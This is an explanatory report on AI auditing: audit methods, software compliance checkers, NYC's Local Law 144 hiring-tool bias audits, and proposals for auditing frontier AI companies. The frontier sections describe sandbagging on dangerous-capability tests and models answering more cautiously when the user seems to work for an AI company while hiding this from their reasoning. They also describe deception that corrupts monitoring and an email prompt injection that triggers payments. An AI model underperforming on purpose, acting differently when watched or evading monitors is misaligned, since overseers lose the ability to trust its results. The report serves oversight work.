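Sampling documents has the same weakness. If 12 of 1,200 approval records are faulty and an auditor reads 60 chosen at random, there is about a 54% chance that the auditor will miss all the faulty ones. A computer can search all 1,200 for a missing name or an approval given after only two seconds, so sampling makes sense mainly for questions that need human judgement, such as whether a doctor's stated reason fits the case.

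### The opinion, and where the analogy with accounting fails

Financial auditors choose between four opinions. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair, a qualified opinion means they are fair apart from a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they are seriously wrong. With a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why. The same scheme would suit the hospital audit. If the auditor had checked the whole human-oversight section and found only the locum fault, a qualified opinion might be right. If the hospital had refused to hand over its logs, the auditor should have issued a disclaimer.

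Besides the audit opinion, Lam and colleagues borrow much else from accounting, including its rules on independence, standards for evidence and training in quality control. But they say AI auditing lacks several things that make those practices work. AI auditors have no widely accepted set of opinions, so a reader can't be sure what "passed" means. Few have formal training, and most learn to make difficult judgements on the job. Accountants also work within a system of standard-setters and regulators that took a very long time to build.

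The most serious weakness is opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its system. Little prevents an AI auditor from attracting clients with an easy audit, and a strict auditor may lose business. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Lam and her co-authors all worked for a business that sells these audits, and their warning about the market is more credible because they had a commercial interest in the method.

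An AI system can also change after it is audited, whereas financial accounts cover a year that has already ended. The company behind the head-CT tool could release version 4.3 the day after the audit. Once the hospital installed it, the certificate would still be accurate, but only about version 4.2, which the hospital would no longer be using.

### Documents, behaviour and organisations

The hospital's auditor read documents, tested the system and asked people how they worked. Many audits do only one of these.

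An audit of documents is cheap and can cover years of decisions, including ones that nobody can test any more, but it misses differences between what an organisation wrote and what happens. The override procedure, for example, was clear and current but wrong about locums. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a way to look for such differences. The researchers compared an AI companion's descriptions of itself with users' judgements, the system's logs and its source code, and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The "unresolved" category is useful because without it an auditor may count a claim as true just because nobody has disproved it.

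An audit of behaviour produces direct evidence, but only about what the auditor thought to test, and only if someone has invented a suitable test. According to *VERA* (2026), COMPL-AI, a project by two research institutes and a company, translates the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and links 12 of them to public benchmarks. COMPL-AI's creators say it isn't official software for auditing legal compliance.

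Benchmarks usually test a model in isolation, but many failures arise when it interacts with other software, people or suppliers. The locum fault was in the account system, so the override would have failed even with a perfect head-CT model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite an earlier count that found more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They searched the literature up to late 2024 and found 58 documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Aviation has required such audits for decades, but they can still fail. Davis and colleagues trace the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, partly to control software that had not been adequately reviewed and pilots who had not learned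 to counter its errors.

An audit of an organisation looks at responsibilities, incentives and decisions. It can explain why a fault arose and why the manager didn't know about it. But an organisation with clear responsibilities, good training and regular meetings can still run a tool that misses bleeds. People may also describe how the organisation's processes should work rather than how they do work.

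### A prototype tried on two real systems

Kim and colleagues tried to examine both an organisation's process and its results. They set five requirements for their method:

- It covers the process of building a system and the outcomes of that process.
- It includes everyone involved, from leaders to the people the system affects, and every stage from the first idea to monitoring.
- It gives the assessor clear instructions.
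- It produces concrete recommendations.
- It comes with evidence that it is usable and effective.

The method is called assurance instead of auditing because assessors are meant to help improve a system while it is still in development. The assessor interviews people in each role and collects data, code and documents, then uses a rubric to grade each topic twice, once for process and once for outcome, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, when the topic is how a tool fits into existing work, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how people did the task before, and the outcome grade depends on whether the tool fits. The whole system gets one of four grades, the lowest of which means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

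The researchers interviewed four employees about the document-tagging tool at the large company and seven people about the housing tool at the public agency. The company had already shut down the tagging tool. Its leaders had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was technically feasible, and nobody had adequately consulted the staff who were supposed to use the tool. One designer said they had built something no one was asking for. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out.

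No benchmark would have revealed these problems. An assessor who had interviewed the future users at the start might have saved the company the cost of building the tagging tool. In both organisations, people had also left or joined during the project, so some early decisions were hard to reconstruct. This is a good reason to audit early, though an early audit can't show how the finished system behaves.

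The trials covered only part of the method. The researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. They revised their questions based on the first trial, so they could try the revised version on only one system. Some users without a technical background struggled with the questions, and one thought that people in need of housing might not understand them at all.

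The six outside experts judged the method from a ten-minute presentation, without using it. They found it comprehensive and easy to learn, but one said it was too high-level and another said it was less suited to general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to this kind of outside review. If that is typical, voluntary audits will mostly cover organisations that already expect to do well.

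### Can software do the checking?

Compliance assessments are slow and expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 for each AI system. Much of the work is comparing text with requirements, which language models can do quickly.

ComplianceAtlas, software by Driouich and colleagues, applies fixed rules and uses a language model for ambiguous answers. It made no errors when it checked how long companies keep logs. Two experts had identified 37 gaps in the 41 questionnaire answers used for the test. The reported rates imply that the software flagged 40 gaps, of which 32 were real, and missed the other five. Its combined score was 0.83, well above the 0.53 scored by the best alternative, a general language model given a few examples.

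A compliance officer could probably dismiss eight false alarms in an afternoon, but the five missed gaps matter more because nobody looks for a gap that the software didn't list. The developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In early tests, a step that compares answers cut false alarms from 69% to 12%, but at aggressive settings the share of real gaps that the software found fell from 100% to 71%.

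Even if the software scored perfectly, a wrong answer in the questionnaire could still make its results wrong. One gap it checks for is a missing or inadequate override. If the hospital answered that any radiologist can override any flag at any time, the software would probably find no gap, even though the locums would still be unable to move a flagged scan down. Driouich and colleagues warn about false assurance and want experts to review the results.

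Marino and colleagues tested ten language models on longer documents. They used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, and three people with legal training scored each one from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the AI Act. The best model came within one point of the median human score on all but seven excerpts. But a one-point error can turn an uncertain case into a probable pass. Some models also tended to score too high. One scored above the human median on 54% of the excerpts and below it on only 2%.

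The experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they scored one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. A model can closely match the middle score even where the experts haven't settled what the law requires, because that score doesn't show their disagreement. Marino and colleagues also point out that developers could write their documentation to score well with the model that will assess it.

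Other models have been too strict. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) asked several models to check a fictional manufacturer against the German government's catalogue of IT security requirements. The best model classified 32% of 3,497 requirements correctly. Because the company fully met 2,854 of them, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 82%. The models found relevant passages but couldn't tell whether a passage only mentioned a safeguard or proved the company had implemented it.

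All the models in these two experiments are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do considerably better. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the AI Act to three general assistants and five specialised ones, and found that specialisation didn't guarantee better performance. An auditor who uses such a tool should therefore test it on cases with known answers. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends recording the version of each auditing agent and its instructions, and evaluating the agents regularly alongside the system under audit. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a new result comes from a change in the system or in the auditor's software.

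Software can also run tests, so that an audit doesn't have to rely on what an organisation writes. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks and found that these relied on documents and lacked continuous monitoring. They propose that software should continuously collect evidence from running systems and use it to mark each requirement as passed or failed. Their framework reached the top level of their own benchmark, which is weak evidence that it works. But the idea suits the override well. Every night, a program could log in with each type of account, move a dummy scan up and down, and alert someone if a change failed. It would have caught the locum fault within a day if the hospital had included a locum account in the test.

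## What happened when New York City made audits mandatory?

The imaginary hospital chose to hire an auditor and hand over its logs. Many organisations wouldn't, so some legislators want to make AI audits compulsory. New York City was the first to do so, with Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers in the city to get an independent audit for race and sex bias before they use certain hiring software, and to publish the results. Two research teams and the state's auditors have since examined how the law works in practice.

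### What employers have to do

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. The employer has to post a summary of the audit results on its website, and it must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool.

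Employers, rather than vendors, are responsible for making sure a tool has been audited, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Vendors may arrange audits for their customers, but the employer is liable if no audit was done. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

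Local Law 144 requires employers to have their tools audited and to publish the results, but it doesn't require them to act on those results. If an audit shows that a tool selects men at twice the rate of women, the employer can post that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. Other laws, enforced by other agencies, still ban discrimination.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

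The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 36 of 180 from group B:

group A: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

group B: 36 ÷ 180 = 20%

impact ratio for group B: 20% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.67

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. To reach this "four-fifths" mark, the tool would have to select at least 44 people from group B. The mark is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

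Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The city's rules include a worked example with 23 ratios, only one of which is below 0.8. The tool in the example selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Such small groups produce unreliable figures, so the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women fall below that threshold, so an auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio under 0.8.

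Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5% and their ratio is 0.33, but the published audit would still show 1.

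### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking through its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. In total, they found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, with 11 employers having published both.

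Some 95% of employers had no audit that outsiders could find, but this doesn't prove that they broke the law. An employer may not use any such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It may also have hidden its audit deep in its website, or commissioned one and kept it private. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

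The definition of a covered tool causes much of the problem. The software has to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which under the city's rules means that the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's CV score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work test 30% each, therefore needs an audit, while an employer that uses the same tool but weights all three equally does not.

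Applicants can't see these weights, and the employer may not know how much the score influences its recruiters. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a biased system changed professionals' choices even though the professionals were free to ignore it. A tool that an employer regards as one input among several can still do harm, and this law exempts it from an audit.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, an effect of the law that may not have been intended.

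Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that threshold. Several also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and it didn't reply when the researchers asked about it.

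A cautious lawyer might recommend keeping such a report private. At $1,500 a day, fines for a year without a published audit would total at most $547,500, and the city would impose them only if it noticed the violation. A published ratio of 0.67 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

### What 116 audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits and combined the results into one dataset. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

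In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That seems to contradict the nine in 386 that Wright's team found, but the two teams counted different things. An audit with 23 ratios has 23 chances to fall below the mark. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of doing so, independently of the others, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one:

1 − (1 − 9/386)²³ ≈ 0.42

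Some of these low ratios come from very small groups and may be due to chance, so neither figure measures what share of hiring tools is biased.

Missing data make the ratios even harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city forbids auditors to infer the missing information, so auditors calculate the ratios without these applicants and report how many they left out.

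Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. For each group, they assumed that every applicant with unknown details belonged to it, and calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 180 women, while another 60 applicants haven't stated their sex. The published ratio for women is 25% ÷ 30%, or 0.83. If all 60 were women the tool rejected, women's true selection rate would be 45 ÷ 240, or 18.75%, and the ratio would be 0.63. If all 60 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.46.

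By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, about 28 of the 60 would then be women, and if the tool had rejected all of them, the ratio would be 0.72. These results aren't evidence that the tools discriminate, but a published ratio of 0.83 doesn't rule it out.

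The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time, and the employers needn't be hiring for the same kind of job. Here is an invented example of what pooling can do:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 for women |
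| Employer 2 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 for men |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each employer could post the bottom line, and an applicant could not discover the other two. According to Gerchick and colleagues, reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Combining different kinds of job can hide a disparity in the same way. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

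If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores usually make every group look much the same, however the tool treats real applicants.

Some auditors also got the basic calculation wrong. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Another required item, the date the employer first used the tool, was missing from 86% of the audits.

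### An agency that waited for complaints

An active regulator could have caught many of these faults. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, summarises the review's methods and findings. DCI sells bias audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement, but the law firm DLA Piper gives a similar account in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

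The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information and complaints line, and posed as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

A better complaint line would help only a little. A rejected applicant would complain only if she suspected that software had scored her and that the score had counted more than any other factor. Recruiters are best placed to know this, but they have little reason to report it.

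The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of these. But researchers had found all 32 companies through their published audits, so the sample could not include an employer that ignored the law completely.

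The department had better methods available. It had written a formal enforcement workbook but didn't use it for this review, and it could have asked the city's technology office for help. Wright and colleagues had thought the law didn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. Limited resources are a fair explanation, but the lack of evidence is a weak defense because a department that waits for complaints won't see violations that nobody reports.

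Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, proper tracking of complaints, more technical help, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said its investigators would interview people and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

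The city's new leaders may enforce the law more strictly. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. A published fine for using an unaudited tool would be stronger evidence of change than any of these.

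### What other legislators can learn

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, because the public audits come from the few employers that chose to publish them and there are no comparable figures from before the law. The law had no pass mark and very little enforcement, so its results are poor evidence that a stricter law would fail. They are more useful for judging particular design choices, which would probably cause the same problems elsewhere.

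A law could avoid much of the uncertainty about coverage by defining tools by their use, such as "software that ranks job applicants", regardless of how much weight the employer gives the ranking. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach by listing recruitment among its high-risk uses. It also places most duties on the provider, which knows how the system works. A city would find that harder because it has little power over software companies based elsewhere. A law could also require employers that consider themselves exempt to file a short statement explaining why, giving inspectors a list to check.

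Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and a standard format. Employers would have to keep old audits online rather than overwrite them as some New York employers did. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. With a central register, the department could have asked the other 12 employers whether they were still using the tool.

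Some American states have chosen not to require audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut will require detailed notices from October 2027. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test carefully and keep the results. In New York, a careful audit with a bad result mainly creates evidence against the employer.

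## How deep must an audit of a frontier AI company go?

New York's auditors had to calculate one kind of ratio for one kind of tool. A frontier AI company, which develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, is much harder to audit. It runs many versions of its models at once, uses some only internally, and keeps much of the evidence about their safety secret. Six companies have nevertheless agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

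In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors described how such audits could work. Fortune (2026) reported the same month that Brundage had launched AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for independent audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the nonprofit plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become the auditor itself. Some of the co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test frontier models and would gain influence if companies adopted the proposal.

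### Four kinds of risk and a whole company

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model for cyberattacks or fraud
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customers' data
- harm that emerges from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

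They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident that involved a frontier system and caused very significant harm. This check is useful, but only for harms that have already happened and been reported. They deliberately left out slow social changes, such as people losing skills, and concentrated on harms that an auditor can link directly to a company's actions.

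For each kind of risk, the auditor verifies the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. In some areas, the auditor has little to compare those practices with. California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't cover harms such as emotional dependence, and company policies cover them only partly.

The proposed audit covers the whole company, including its models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and what incentives those people have.

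### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens, which an invented company can illustrate.

Suppose an auditor sends 500 dangerous requests to the company's public assistant, which refuses 490. The company's researchers, however, use a version that has no refusal training and can change code on the company's servers. The auditor has tested only the safer system. This omission could easily matter in practice. The OpenAI model that gained internet access in September 2026 was still in training, so an audit of released products would not have covered it.

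Three weeks after the audit, the product team relaxes the assistant's safety filter because it has been blocking chemistry students. The model's weights and name stay the same, but the assistant now refuses only 430 of the same 500 requests. The report was accurate when the auditor signed it but is now out of date.

Tools that are safe separately can also be unsafe when connected. The company has one tool that summarises emails and another that pays invoices. The auditor plants hidden instructions in an email and finds that they do no harm, because the email tool can only write summaries. The payment tool passes too, because it takes instructions only from staff. Then the company connects the two so that an agent can read an invoice and pay it, and a stranger's email can now trigger a payment.

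Suppose an auditor confirms that customers need a password, that the company limits how many requests they can send, and that it watches for abuse, but a copy of the model's weights sits on a research server that hundreds of employees can reach. A thief who takes that copy bypasses all of these protections. An audit of the product alone would miss this weakness, even if the company had a target on RAND's scale of security levels.

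Partial audits can also overstate risk. A model that tends to deceive people when tested on its own may do little damage if the software around it restricts what it can do.

### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access, time and methods. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are inadequate, so a high assurance level does not mean that the company is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

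| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Test for dangerous capabilities; interview key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
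| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view inside key systems; unredacted safety cases; records of decisions and computing use | Repeat some of the company's own tests; check that the audited model is the one in use | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; any document, decision or relevant employee | Monitor models and computing use continuously; review major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
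| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware and tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; destructive tests on sample hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if there was significant investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 is meant for extreme cases, such as checking whether the United States and China are complying with an agreement on AI safety.

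The difference between the levels is clearest for hidden training runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips. In 30 days they provide

100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours

If a company's chips could provide 72 million chip-hours in a month and its records account for 69 million, the missing 3 million equal about 4,200 chips running all month. The gap might be due to maintenance or an undisclosed model. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor mostly has to trust the company's explanation. An AAL-3 auditor can inspect the logs and question the staff, and an AAL-4 auditor also checks whether someone has tampered with the hardware that produced the logs.

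### What the auditor gets to see

With black-box access, an auditor sends questions to a model and reads the answers, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning or the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and all of the model's internal activity as it produces an answer.

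Suppose a model correctly answers only 30 of 100 hard questions about dangerous viruses. The auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor with gray-box access can read the model's reasoning and might find a line about avoiding a high score. If the reasoning contains nothing like that, an auditor with white-box access can search the model's internal activity for signs that it had the right answers.

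Models' written reasoning may be becoming less useful to auditors. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit lab, which gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The average effect was small, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones did not, so an auditor would find the change in behaviour harder to spot.

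Auditors also need evidence from outside the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results. A "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. Interviews also matter. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

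### Keeping secrets on both sides

Companies worry that auditors will leak valuable or dangerous information. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a small team may read the sensitive files but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on laptops the company monitors. The lead auditor can divide the material so that no single person sees everything. The board then receives the full report, and the public receives a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

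Auditors need confidentiality too, because a company that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, and a good score will then mean very little. The proposal calls for companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without consent. Auditors can also put unusual marker text among the questions and later check whether a model has learned it.

Some software can protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, PySyft, which runs tests inside a sealed part of the computer's hardware. They tried it only on small models that weren't in commercial use. A more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size. These proofs still need too much computing power to be practical at scale.

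### When a finding should expire

The invented company's filter changed after three weeks, so its audit report needed to state when its findings would lapse. A useful finding might apply only to model 7.1 with filter settings 12 and no access to payment tools. It would lapse after six months, or sooner if any of these conditions changed or a serious incident occurred. The auditor would then have to renew, change or withdraw it.

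The faster something can change, the more often auditors need to check it. Brundage and colleagues propose yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, with extra reviews after events such as a major training run or release. Software would continuously monitor anything that can change overnight. For example, it could send a model the same questions every day and look for unexpected differences in the answers. But researchers don't yet know how reliably this would reveal smaller changes, such as an edit to the model's standing instructions. They also haven't agreed how big a change must be to require a new audit.

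Even a careful review can be late. In November 2026, METR published its conclusions about the models Anthropic had as of 15 July, almost four months earlier.

### How much access assessors have had

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at the start of 2026, most outside assessors had the same access as ordinary users. They rarely had more than a few weeks to do their work, and often had only days. Some companies replaced the model under test with a weaker one, without warning, when their servers were busy. Most assessments measured models' dangerous capabilities or their tendency to deceive. The paper's researchers knew of none that explicitly examined a company's safety culture, and of no outside tests of Chinese models before release. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had deeper access to some models and found problems that developers fixed before release.

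METR's work shows how access has grown since then. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, which an audit of public products would miss. Over four weeks, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The duration fits AAL-1, but some of the access was closer to AAL-2.

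Even with greater access, METR didn't agree with everything Anthropic reported. In March, after reading an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also said it hadn't assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave certain non-public evidence out of the report.

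In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The METR team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

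Three weeks later METR published two reports. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

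This arrangement has much in common with AAL-2, and Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors among the staff as one way to reach higher levels. AAL-3 would require more than one auditing organisation, the authority to examine anything, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor?

Companies can shop for favorable audit opinions because they choose and pay their own auditors. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A fee that doesn't depend on the result only partly solves the problem, because the auditor may still fear losing the next contract or access to the next model.

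In financial auditing, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit, or ten to stay within a 10% limit. Few companies are at the frontier, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit. Auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI.

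It may be better for someone other than the audited company to pay, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or the whole industry through a levy. There is little evidence on which model works best. One exception is an experiment with pollution audits in India that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. When auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund, and subject to repeat checks, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method.

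METR already avoids fees from the companies it assesses and runs on donations, although it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building with some of them, as quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Donations can raise suspicions too. AVERI's $7.5 million in funding came partly from AI company employees, The Decoder reported. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

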